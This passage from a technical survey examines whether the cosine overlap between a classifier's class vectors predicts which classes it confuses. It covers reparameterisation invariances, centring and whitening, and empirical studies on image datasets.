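Part of the imbalance arises at the start of training. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) proves that classes with more examples receive larger initial updates. The paper also trained a ResNet-50 on an unbalanced version of ImageNet and measured recall, the share of a class's examples that the classifier labels correctly. Recall was high on both training and test images for frequent classes, but for rare classes it was about half as high on test images as on training images. Lengths and biases alone cannot explain that drop, since the same head produced both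 figures. The hidden states of new images from rare classes must differ from those of the few training images.

Li and colleagues identify another source of one-sided errors when there are few examples. If a class's images vary widely, the average of a few of them is a less accurate estimate of the class's centre. The estimated centre therefore tends to lie farther from new images of that class, and the classifier more often assigns them to a more compact class. This effect fades as the number of examples grows.

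A confusion matrix mixes the effects of class imbalance with those of similarity between classes. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, try to separate the two by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. In the nine-to-one example, this changes the confusion rates from 54 and 1.8 percent to 13 percent in both directions, fairly close to the 16 percent for the same classes when they are equally common. With two classes the rescaled matrix is always symmetric, but with three or more it need not be, so it can still contain one-sided confusion that no symmetric measure could reproduce.

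## Changing the cosine without changing a prediction

Two softmax heads can give every input the same probabilities even though the overlap between cat and dog is 0.96 in one and −1 in the other. Part of any overlap therefore depends on how the weights are written down. Adding the same vector to every class vector changes the overlaps without changing the probabilities, and so does changing the coordinates of the hidden state.

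### Adding the same vector to every class

If we add a vector u to every class vector, the logit of class i becomes

(wᵢ + u) · h + bᵢ = zᵢ + u · h

The extra term u · h differs between inputs but is the same for every class. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no probability changes. The margin-to-noise ratio stays the same too, because it depends only on wᵢ − wⱼ.

The overlaps can change a great deal. Suppose the class vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and u is perpendicular to all of them and has length s. The dot product of two shifted vectors is s², and the squared length of each is 1 + s², so

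overlap = s² / (1 + s²)

The cosine is 0.5 for s = 1, 0.9 for s = 3 and 0.99 for s = 10. A head with orthogonal class vectors can therefore make the same predictions as one with near-parallel class vectors.

A suitable shift can give any single pair of classes any overlap from −1 to just below 1. The example head has the class vectors (4, 3, 0) for cat, (3, 4, 0) for dog and (4, −4, 7) for truck. Subtracting the average of cat and dog, (3.5, 3.5, 0), from all three vectors makes cat and dog exact opposites. For the hidden state (1, 0.5, 0), this lowers every logit by 5.25, so the probabilities don't change. Adding a very long vector to all three would instead push the overlap of cat and dog towards 1. Because the same shift applies to every class vector, it can't set each pair's overlap separately.

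This does not hold for separate sigmoid probes, because adding the same amount to every logit can push some of them across their thresholds. If u · h is 1 for some input, a probe with a logit of −0.5 moves to 0.5, its probability rises from 38 to 62 percent, and its prediction changes from no to yes. A shift is harmless only if u · h is the same for every input, because the biases can then cancel it.

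### Nearly parallel probes that read accurately

Such a harmless shift is the basis of a result by Garg and colleagues about banks of linear probes. They prove that all the probe vectors can be nearly parallel, and all the representation vectors nearly parallel too, while every probe still reads its concept accurately. Here is a version with two concepts in four dimensions:

| Concept | Representation vector | Probe vector |
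|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| happy | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's representation vector and 0 with the other's, so both readings are exact. Yet the two probe vectors have an overlap of 0.9, and so do the two representation vectors. Each probe vector has an overlap of only 0.1 with its own concept's representation vector.

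The general construction starts from near-orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b*. The representation vectors are aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and the probe vectors are bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*. The probe vectors share a common shift, u = λb*, which gives the overlaps calculated above, about 0.9 for λ = 3 and 0.99 for λ = 10. In a softmax head, the shift would be harmless for any hidden state because it cancels between classes. Here it doesn't cancel, but it is harmless because b* is nearly orthogonal to every representation vector, so λb* · h is close to zero.

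When the concepts outnumber the dimensions, their vectors can't all be orthogonal, and the shift can increase a probe's response to other concepts. If the starting vectors have absolute overlaps of at most μ, that response can reach (1 + λ)²μ, which is 16μ for λ = 3. To keep the same guarantee, the starting overlaps must be 16 times smaller, so the random construction needs 256 times as many dimensions. This increases the constant but not the growth rate, which is still k² log m.

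The construction also needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the true strength, then the overlap of two probe vectors is at most

εγ² / (1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)² / γ⁴)

If all vectors have length 1, a probe vector can have a dot product near 1 with its representation vector only if the two point in almost the same direction. Since the probe must also barely respond to other concepts, different concepts need nearly orthogonal directions. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.15 for γ = 1 and 0.59 for γ = 1.1. In the example above, where every vector has a length of 3.2, the limit rules out nothing.

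### Changing the coordinates of the hidden state

Classes A and B from earlier have the class vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), with an overlap of 0.98, but are hardly ever confused. If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 10 and divide the first entry of both class vectors by 10, the class vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with an overlap of 0. Every logit stays the same because the two changes cancel. Scaling by 100 instead of 10 would give an overlap of −0.98.

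The same works for any invertible matrix A, meaning one that another matrix can undo. If each class vector wᵢ becomes Awᵢ and each hidden state h becomes A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with rows and columns swapped, then every dot product wᵢ · h stays the same, but the overlaps between class vectors generally change. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines.

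If the class vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as classes, such a change of coordinates can turn them into any other linearly independent set of the same size. It can therefore make every overlap zero, or every overlap 0.99. With more classes than dimensions, the overlaps can't change as freely, because the Welch bound holds in every coordinate system.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that the common shift and the linear change are the only freedoms a softmax head without biases has, under two conditions. The hidden states must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between class vectors, in both heads. If two such heads then give the same probabilities on every input, there is exactly one invertible matrix A and one vector c for which

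wᵢ* = Awᵢ + c and h* = A⁻ᵀh

where the stars mark the second head. The proof begins with the fact that equal probabilities allow the logits of the two heads to differ only by a number common to all classes. Subtracting the logit of class 1 from the others removes this number. Any d classes with independent differences then supply d equations for the d entries of h*, and their solution is the same linear function of h for every input. Putting it back into the equations fixes the differences between the new class vectors, and c is whatever remains to place class 1.

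They also checked numerically that these changes leave the predictions the same. They took a random head with 10 classes and 32 dimensions, gave it 1,000 random hidden states, and rewrote the head in 100 ways. The largest change in any probability was 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. This check can't settle whether other kinds of change would also preserve the predictions, because the differences between ten class vectors span at most nine of the 32 dimensions. The hidden state can therefore also change in directions that don't affect any logit difference. The same is true of an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions, but a language model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions can meet the conditions.

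The theorem requires identical probabilities, which separately trained networks never have. Lee and Kondor show that if two networks' logits are close on average, their hidden states are close to a linear transformation of each other, with an error that depends on the head. Close probabilities don't guarantee this. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) explain that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between predicted probabilities, even when no linear map brings their hidden states close together. Changing the logits of very improbable classes hardly affects the divergence but can require large changes in the hidden states. Two networks that almost always agree may therefore differ in geometry by more than a change of coordinates.

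### Cosines in recommenders, word vectors and image networks

Researchers met this problem earlier with word vectors. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn one vector for each word and another for each context. Their training objective depends only on the products of the two, so the word vectors can change in ways that alter their cosines but not the objective. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that these changes have d(d + 1)/2 − 1 adjustable numbers in d dimensions, or 45,149 for vectors with 300 entries. Researchers commonly tuned an exponent that rescales the vectors to get better scores on word-similarity tests. Carrington and colleagues show that this only selects another solution that fits the training objective equally well.

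In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) ask the same question about recommender systems, which use the dot product of a user vector and an item vector to predict what the user will choose. They compare two penalties on large weights during training, one of which applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors. Under that penalty, stretching a dimension in the item vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in the user vectors changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. With as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, while another gives different cosines. Rescaling can also change the cosines when there are fewer dimensions. In a simulation with 20,000 users, 1,000 items in five clusters and 50 dimensions, three reasonable rescalings produced very different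 patterns of similarity between items.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried the linear change on two trained image classifiers, a small network for handwritten digits and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a test accuracy of 68 percent. Cain multiplied the hidden states by an invertible matrix and the head by its inverse. All the predicted labels stayed the same, and the logits moved by about 0.00001, but the cosine between two images' hidden states changed on average by 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

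These cosines are between hidden states, not class vectors, and the same change can affect the two kinds of cosine differently. In the example with classes A and B, the multiplication by 10 lowers the overlap of the class vectors from 0.98 to 0 but raises the cosine between the class means from 0.98 to 0.9998.

Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change, and reports a difference of roughly 28 percent in both networks. This is one minus the Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either), so about one neighbour in six was replaced. The effect grew with the matrix's condition number, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. At 1, the matrix is a rotation or reflection and the cosines don't change. At 20, on CIFAR-10, the average change in cosine was 0.08, and 37 percent of images had a different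 nearest neighbour.

The experiment shows how far cosines can move without affecting the output. Because Cain chose the matrices, it does not measure how much cosines vary between trained networks. Cain also notes that fewer such changes may be possible in larger networks with features such as normalisation layers.

### Does training settle the matter?

Training returns one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that the angles are properties of the weights and the training procedure together, not of the function the network computes. A more general conclusion requires evidence that the angles are stable across random starting points and training runs. Some of the evidence suggests they are. For example, Jiang and colleagues' network placed cat and dog side by side in each of five runs.

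For the common shift, we can work out what training does. Each example changes class vector i by η(tᵢ − pᵢ)h. Over all classes, the targets tᵢ add up to 1 and so do the predicted probabilities pᵢ, so the total change is

η (Σtᵢ − Σpᵢ) h = η (1 − 1) h = 0

The mean of the class vectors therefore stays where it started, whatever the data. Random initialization puts it close to zero. For 1,000 independent random vectors, the mean is only about 3 percent as long as a typical vector.

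Weight decay removes even this remainder, because it shrinks the mean along with the class vectors and the gradients add nothing back. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the mean halves about every 14,000 steps, so a head that started with a common component of length 3 would eventually lose it.

This argument holds for plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. It fails for Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, because Adam divides each weight's correction by a running estimate of that correction's usual size. The divisors differ between classes, so the corrections no longer add up to zero. The argument also fails if the model uses the same vectors for input and output, since the input-side corrections need not cancel. That may be why so many of the models in which Guha found a high average similarity share these vectors.

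The architecture limits which linear changes are possible. Many image networks apply a ReLU just before the head, so their hidden states have no negative entries. A rotation would generally create negative entries, which the layer could not produce. But a unit can still be multiplied by a positive number s. Since ReLU(sx) = s ReLU(x), the layer below can multiply the unit's input by s. Rescaling single units this way is enough to change overlaps, as it did for A and B.

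Many language models allow an even simpler change of this kind. Just before the head, they multiply each entry of the hidden state by a learned number, its gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching entry in every class vector leaves all outputs unchanged. So for the same model, researchers who multiply the gains into the class vectors before comparing them will get different overlaps from those who don't.

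Weight decay can also determine these scales. Suppose the squares of a ReLU unit's incoming weights sum to a², and those of its outgoing weights sum to b². Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s changes the total penalty to s²a² + b²/s², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Similarly, Steck and colleagues prove that if the penalty applies to their recommender's user vectors and item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. They leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. The penalty selects the smallest weights, and small weights need not put similar items close together. But if weight decay applies to a language model's class vectors and not to its gains, it doesn't determine the scales, because a larger gain always allows smaller class vectors and so a smaller penalty.

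Replying to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of normalisation and proves that the rescaling ambiguity disappears if all the vectors have length 1. In a softmax head, giving only the class vectors length 1 rules out the effect of a common shift, because their overlap then equals 1 − ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/2, and a shift doesn't change wᵢ − wⱼ. It doesn't rule out the effect of the linear change, since suitable rescaling can turn the unit vectors along (10, 1) and (10, −1) into those along (1, 1) and (1, −1). To prevent that, the hidden states must also have a fixed length and point in enough different directions.

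### Subtracting the mean class vector

For a trained head, centring removes the common shift by subtracting the mean class vector from every class vector. Adding u to every class vector also adds u to the mean, so the subtraction cancels it. Nielsen and colleagues centre the class vectors at the outset because this changes no probability.

Centred overlaps depend on the list of classes, however. With only cat and dog on the list, centring always produces opposite vectors and an overlap of −1. With truck added, the mean is (3.67, 1, 2.33), and the overlaps change as follows:

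| Pair | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| cat and truck | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| dog and truck | −0.09 | −0.99 |

Truck now looks like the opposite of both animals, whereas before it looked unrelated to them, even though the classifier makes the same predictions. Adding a hundred kinds of vehicle to the list would move the mean closer to truck and change the overlaps again.

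### Whitening

Centring does nothing about linear changes. Whitening does, by choosing coordinates in which the hidden states vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states over some set of inputs, each hidden state becomes Σ^(−1/2)h and each class vector becomes Σ^(1/2)wᵢ. The overlap of two class vectors is then

wᵢᵀΣwⱼ / √(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ × wⱼᵀΣwⱼ)

This is the correlation between the two classes' logits over those inputs. It doesn't depend on the coordinates, because the logits don't. Adding the same vector to every class vector still changes it, because that adds the same amount to both logits, an amount that varies with the input. The class vectors therefore need to be centred first.

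The choice makes a large difference. In Cain's digit network, the variance of the hidden states ranged from 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another. Whitening them takes a matrix with a condition number of about 49, more than twice that of the matrix that gave 37 percent of the CIFAR-10 images a new nearest neighbour. Unlike raw overlap, whitening also requires a set of inputs, and the result depends on which inputs are used.

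A well-defined overlap doesn't have to predict confusion either. Suppose A and B are equally common, and the second entry of their hidden states has a noise of 0.1. If the noise in the first entry is also 0.1, whitening without centring lowers the overlap between A and B from 0.98 to about 0. If the noise in the first entry is 5, whitening raises the overlap to 0.999. The classifier hardly ever confuses A and B in either case.

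Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a different choice for language models, the causal inner product. Its purpose is to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as subtracting a constant vector from every class vector and then applying an invertible matrix, with a matching change to the hidden states that cancels the matrix. These are the two changes the softmax head allows without altering any probability. In practice the matrix whitens the class vectors instead of the hidden states. This needs no inputs, and shifting all the original class vectors equally or applying a linear change to the original head doesn't affect the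 resulting overlaps.

Whitening only gives a useful measure of overlap if there are many more classes than dimensions. With at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions, and independent differences between them, whitening the centred class vectors always produces a regular simplex, so every pair has the same overlap. Any other measure that uses only the class vectors and is unaffected by linear changes has the same problem. It must give the same result for every such set of vectors, because a linear change can turn any one set into any other. In an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions, two breeds of terrier would have an overlap of −0.001, and so would a terrier and a teapot.

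## Measured links between overlap and confusion

The overlaps between a head's class vectors can change without changing any of its predictions, so overlap does not necessarily predict confusion. Ordinary training may still produce heads in which the two are correlated. Testing this requires comparing the overlaps between a trained network's class vectors with counts of its mistakes.

### Correlations across all pairs of classes

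In *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors*, Gabi Shalev, Gal-Lev Shalev and Joseph Keshet tested whether overlap predicts confusion in image networks trained on four collections of small photographs. For every pair of classes, they compared the overlap of the two class vectors with the number of images of one class that the network labelled as the other. They used the Spearman correlation, which ranks the pairs by each quantity and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

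| Collection | Classes | Correlation, ordinary head | Correlation, cosine head |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The cosine heads use the cosine between the hidden state and each class vector as the logit, so every logit lies between −1 and 1. In all eight cases, the network tended to make more mistakes between classes whose vectors were closer together. The correlations could not easily reach 1, because each pair of classes has one overlap but two confusion counts, one for each direction.

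The higher figures for the cosine heads come from networks that had learned their task badly. Their accuracy was between 52 and 80 percent on the two ten-class collections and between 13 and 30 percent on the larger ones. With 200 classes, such a head can give the right class a probability of at most 3.6 percent, even if the hidden state points along the right class vector and opposite to all the others. The probabilities therefore stay nearly uniform, and each training step resembles the first, which gave cat and dog an overlap of 0.8 in the four-class head.

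The hidden states of these networks also pointed in almost the same direction as the vector of the predicted class, with an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99. Cosine heads don't use vector lengths and have no biases, so they meet most of the conditions under which overlap determines the pairwise error rate, and a strong correlation is expected. The results for ordinary heads are more representative of the networks people use.

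### What a rank correlation leaves open

Someone who wants to use overlap as a warning of confusion only needs a list of the pairs with the highest overlap. The list's precision is the share of its pairs that the network really confuses, and its recall is the share of all confused pairs that it contains. A rank correlation measures neither, particularly if the network never confuses most pairs.

Take a classifier with 100 classes, and so 4,950 pairs. Suppose a test finds mistakes in 250 of the pairs, a different number in each, and none in the other 4,700. Here are four ways in which overlap could rank the pairs:

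| Position of the 250 confused pairs in the overlap ranking | Rank correlation | Confused pairs among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At the top, in the right order | 0.38 | 50 |
| In the right order, but behind 250 harmless pairs | 0.34 | 0 |
| The 50 most confused at the top, the rest at random | 0.08 | 50 |
| All at random | 0 | 2 or 3 |

Although the second ranking has four times the correlation of the third, it is useless as a short list of warnings, while the third is excellent.

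Even the first ranking, which no other could beat, has a Spearman correlation of only 0.38. The 4,700 harmless pairs all tie at zero mistakes but differ in overlap, which lowers the correlation. If a share t of the pairs ties at zero, the correlation cannot exceed about √(1 − t³).

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, and the networks with ordinary heads got roughly 2,500 of them wrong. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of classes, counting "cat as dog" and "dog as cat" separately, so at least 73 percent of the pairs must have no test errors. The correlation on test images could therefore be at most 0.78. The published correlation of 0.61 is fairly high compared with that limit, and it doesn't show that overlap predicts confusion less well on CIFAR-100 than on the ten-class collections.

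The correlation of 0.79 reported for Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret. The dataset has 10,000 labelled images outside its training set, and even the least accurate of the three networks with ordinary heads got only about 4,500 wrong. With so few errors spread over 39,800 ordered pairs of classes, the correlation could be at most 0.55. The reported value must come from more errors, perhaps including errors on training images, or from a different way of ranking ties.

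### Comparison with activations and earlier mistakes

Yuchi Tian, Ziyuan Zhong and colleagues measured precision directly in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*. They counted a pair of classes as truly confused if its two-way confusion score was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. Then they tested how well they could find these pairs using each of two distances.

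The first distance uses activations throughout the network. For each class, Tian and colleagues recorded how often each unit's output exceeded 0.5 on the images that the network assigned to that class. Each class thus gets a list of frequencies, one per unit, and the distance between two lists should be small for classes that the network confuses. The second distance, used as a baseline, is the distance between two class vectors. It ranks the pairs exactly as overlap does if all class vectors have the same length; otherwise, the lengths also affect the ranking.

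For each method, they inspected the closest 1 percent of pairs:

| Collection | Pairs inspected | Truly confused: class vectors | Truly confused: activations | Truly confused: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49 | 22 (45%) | 39 (80%) | 2 (4%) |
| ImageNet | 4,995 | 1,591 (32%) | 1,073 (21%) | 65 (1%) |
| COCO | 31 | 26 (84%) | 31 (100%) | 1 (3%) |

COCO is a collection of photographs that can each have several labels, so the mistakes there are false alarms.

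Short lists of pairs flagged by class vectors contained at least ten times as many confused pairs as random choice did. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, more than half of the flagged pairs were false alarms. The short lists also caught only 8 percent of the confused pairs on CIFAR-100 and 24 percent on ImageNet. Longer lists caught more confused pairs but added many false alarms. On CIFAR-100, a list of 716 pairs caught 39 percent of the confused pairs, and only 16 percent of the flagged pairs were truly confused. On ImageNet, a list of about 70,000 pairs caught 53 percent of the confused pairs, and only 5 percent of the flagged pairs were truly confused.

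On COCO, the Spearman correlation between activation distance and confusion was a modest −0.55 (negative because a smaller distance goes with more confusion), yet the classifier confused the classes in all 31 of the closest pairs.

Activations did better on CIFAR-100 and COCO, and class vectors did better on ImageNet. Tian and colleagues attribute the general drop on ImageNet to the dataset's complexity, which they say makes distances between classes less accurate. This doesn't explain why the drop was smaller for class vectors. The activation method also requires a set of images, but they don't need labels.

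A more direct method is to measure how much the hidden states of two classes overlap. Erbani and colleagues modelled each class as a volume in the space of hidden states. They report that the overlap between these volumes corresponds to the confusion matrix, and that the choice of measure determines which normalised version of the matrix it matches. Unlike the angle between two class vectors, these volumes account for the spread of each class.

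If labelled images are available, one can also predict mistakes from earlier mistakes. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, Nouri (2026) trained a network on the 26 letters for five rounds, tested it on 6,240 unseen images, and picked the eight pairs of letters with the highest average confusion. I and L ranked highest, along with G and Q. A second network, trained for longer, then made 908 errors on 20,800 new images. Those eight pairs, 2.5 percent of the 325 possible, accounted for 614 of the errors, or 68 percent, and I and L alone accounted for 344. Overlap would have to compete with this method wherever a few thousand labelled images exist, but it has the advantage of needing no labelled images.

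### Overlap and errors during training

Measuring a trained network shows the relation between overlap and confusion at only one point in training. Filus and Żarski followed it through 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, in six networks using Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Some of the networks were convolutional (built from small filters that slide across the image), some were vision transformers, and others mixed features of both.

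At each stage, they put the overlaps of all class pairs in one table and the confusion rates in another, rescaled both to 0–1, and computed the cosine between the tables, leaving out the diagonals. The cosine rose steeply, peaked at around epoch 25, then fell somewhat and levelled off. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100.

The highest overlaps followed a similar course, peaking at about epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and epoch 40 in the transformers before they declined. The overlap between cat and dog in the four-class head also rose early and then shrank. (In a network trained until all overlaps are equal, there would be no ranking left to compare with the errors.)

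Filus and Żarski attribute the later fall in agreement to the smaller number of mistakes, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. If every cell of the overlap table holds the same positive number, the table gives no information about which pairs the network confuses. Its cosine with a confusion table that has 1s in a share f of its cells and 0s elsewhere is √f, which is 0.45 when the network confuses 20 percent of the pairs and 0.22 when it confuses 5 percent. A more accurate network can therefore score lower on this measure even if overlap predicts its errors just as well.

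The level of such a cosine can also mislead, because tables of positive numbers have a high cosine even if their patterns are only weakly related. *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) compared tables of class-vector overlaps from 42 pretrained ImageNet networks with a table of the distances between the classes in WordNet. The cosine between the two tables was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every network, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.38.

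Filus and Żarski's second measure avoids the problem of empty cells by using only the mistakes. For each misclassified image, they ranked the other classes by their overlap with the true class and recorded the rank of the wrong label. A score of 1 means the wrong label was always the class with the most overlap, and random mistakes would score 0.5. The score rose early in training and later fell slightly, so the last remaining errors were between somewhat less similar classes, though most errors still involved classes with high overlap. A transformer that failed to learn because its learning rate was too high scored only about 0.5.

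The mistakes of one network, MobileNetV2, suggest why the score slipped. After 5 epochs, the network labelled a clear picture of a missile as a dalmatian. After 50, it mostly mixed up similar things, such as two breeds of dog. By epoch 299, many of the remaining mistakes involved unusual images, including a dog half hidden in a plastic box and an ant that took up very little of the picture. Others were arguably errors in the dataset's labels, such as an ordinary frying pan labelled as a wok. The network can assign a blurred or mislabelled image to almost any class, regardless of overlap.

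Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, come closer to separating precision from recall. They build one graph linking the classes that overlap most and another linking the classes that are most often confused. They compute the share of overlap links that are also confusion links, and the share of confusion links that are also overlap links. The graphs agreed more in neural networks whose overlapping classes shared a narrow WordNet category, such as dog, rather than only a broad one, such as animal. Two neural networks with similar accuracy can thus differ in how closely their overlaps match their errors.

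### Other kinds of classifier

These measurements all come from image networks with a head trained on labelled photographs, and the results may not carry over to other classifiers.

Testing whether overlap predicts confusion in a language model would first require a definition of a mistake, because several next words are often acceptable. It would also require an enormous amount of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million wrong predictions would leave more than 99.9 percent of token pairs with no recorded confusions. A rank correlation over all pairs could then hardly rise above 0.05, however well overlap predicted confusion. Precision on the most-overlapping pairs would be a more sensible measure.

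Zero-shot classifiers, such as the image-text model CLIP, compute each class vector from the name of the class instead of learning it from labelled images. Two such vectors might therefore be close because the names appear in similar texts, even if the objects look different. Filus and Żarski examined CLIP, but they averaged its vectors for the images of each class and compared those averages with WordNet, not with mistakes. They found a cosine of 0.82, similar to the figures for ordinary image networks.

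Researchers also compare vectors from heads that perform different tasks. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) treats a high cosine between a class vector for a medical diagnosis and one for a property of the image's metadata as a sign that the diagnosis relies on a shortcut. Neither head can confuse a diagnosis with a metadata property, so a confusion matrix can't test this interpretation. A suitable test would be to change only the metadata-related features of an image and check whether the predicted diagnosis changes.

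### A common cause

A correlation between overlap and confusion in a given network wouldn't show that the overlap causes the errors, because both could come from the images.

Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, give a precise version of the second half of this explanation. They treat each class as a probability distribution over images, and define the similarity of two classes as the area that their distributions share:

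A = ∫ min(p(x | i), p(x | j)) dx

Here p(x | i) is the probability density of image x in class i. If the classes are equally common, the best possible two-class classifier assigns each image to the class with the higher density. It misclassifies the images in each class that fall where the other class has the higher density, so its two error rates add up to A. If A = 0.2, for instance, they average 10 percent. No arrangement of class vectors could lower that average, because the images don't contain the information needed to tell the classes apart more accurately.

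A photograph of the sun near the horizon, for example, may fit either sunrise or sunset. Arino and Kikuta estimated A for 16 classes of web images from the mistakes of trained networks, and these two were the most similar pair. With an older method based on simple features such as colour, the closest class to each was fighter jet. Because Arino and Kikuta's similarity is calculated from mistakes, it cannot also count as independent evidence of what causes them, but the formula does show that some confusion would remain with any head.

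The first half of the explanation is that shared content also makes the class vectors overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this with experiments on small artificial networks. The experimenters trained ten networks in each setting and checked whether the same pairs of classes had high overlaps in every network. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the overlap patterns from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.17. When all the inputs were correlated, this rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. The data therefore largely determined the overlaps when the inputs were correlated, but chance differences between training runs largely determined them when the inputs were not.

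Classes can also overlap because their objects often appear together. A computer mouse looks nothing like a keyboard, but the two often appear in the same photograph, and the COCO network confused them. Across all pairs of COCO labels, Tian and colleagues' activation distance had a Spearman correlation of magnitude 0.96 with how often the two objects appeared together. Filus and Domańska found that "scuba diver" was among the five classes with the most overlap with "tiger shark" in several networks, and "alp" among the five for "ski". Whether such overlap comes with errors depends on the test photographs. The shared sea background may cause few errors if every shark photograph shows only the shark, but if many also show a diver, either label may be right.

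### Changing the vectors or the images

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the class vectors while the images stay the same. Shalev and colleagues did this by drawing the class vectors at random, setting their lengths to 1 and freezing them before training began. Cat and dog were then no more likely to overlap than cat and truck. These are the results for ordinary heads on a ResNet18, averaged over three runs:

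| Collection | Accuracy, learned vectors | Accuracy, frozen random vectors | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 78.1% | 82.5% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 75.9% | 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.9% | 60.4% | 4% |

Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, and fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in the other two. Part of the gain on STL-10 came from the higher learning rate that the frozen networks could use. When both versions used a rate of 0.01, the frozen ResNet18 reached 81.2 percent.

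A network can therefore do without high overlaps between related classes. If those overlaps had caused most of its mistakes, removing them should have removed most of the mistakes, but the frozen networks still made 80 to 96 percent as many. This is consistent with overlap and confusion having a common cause, but doesn't prove it, because the total number of errors doesn't show which classes were confused, and Shalev and colleagues give no confusion matrix for the frozen networks. If cat and dog were still the most confused pair, with an overlap no higher than any other pair's, overlap could not be the reason. If the networks had begun to confuse classes whose random vectors happened to be close, overlap would be at least part of the cause.

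Besides changing the overlaps, freezing the class vectors fixes their lengths and the biases, and the earlier layers learn to move their hidden states towards the new vectors. So the experiment compares two whole networks, not two heads applied to the same hidden states.

In the cosine heads, the same change raised accuracy from 52 to 83 percent on STL-10 and from 27 to 74 percent on CIFAR-100, again with a ResNet18. The limit on the probabilities was the same with learned and frozen vectors, so it can't explain the gap. Shalev and colleagues conclude that the learned vectors of similar classes had moved so close together that the networks could not train properly. Multiplying the cosines by a well-chosen scale also closed most of the gap, bringing the learned heads to 79 and 73 percent, and larger scales moved the class vectors apart. Extreme overlap can thus seriously impair training, even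 if the moderate overlaps in ordinary heads cause few errors.

Pushing related classes apart doesn't reliably help either, as Jiang and colleagues found when they fixed the cat and dog vectors in opposite directions. Nouri tried a more targeted change, adding a training penalty for the eight confused pairs of letters whenever the hidden state's cosine with the true class vector didn't exceed its cosine with the rival's by a margin of 0.1 to 0.2. Class vectors that overlap by as much as 0.98 still allow a margin of 0.2, so the penalty limits overlap only weakly and acts mainly on where the hidden states lie.

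Errors in the eight pairs fell from 614 to 605. Mistakes between I and L fell from 344 to 334, but those between G and Q rose from 137 to 145. Over the whole test, the new network corrected 124 of the old one's mistakes and made 116 new ones, a difference easily explained by chance. Many people write a capital I and a small l as the same vertical stroke, and training for wider margins gives the network no information about which letter the writer meant.

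Changing the training images reduced confusion more in a preliminary experiment by Tian and colleagues. They added 105 photographs that showed one object from a confused COCO pair without the other, such as a baseball bat without a glove, and retrained the network from scratch. The confusion score fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for bat and glove, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerator and oven. If the objects' frequent appearance together had caused both the confusion and the overlap, the class vectors should also have moved apart. A repeat of the experiment could check this.

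## Equal angles and unequal confusion in neural collapse

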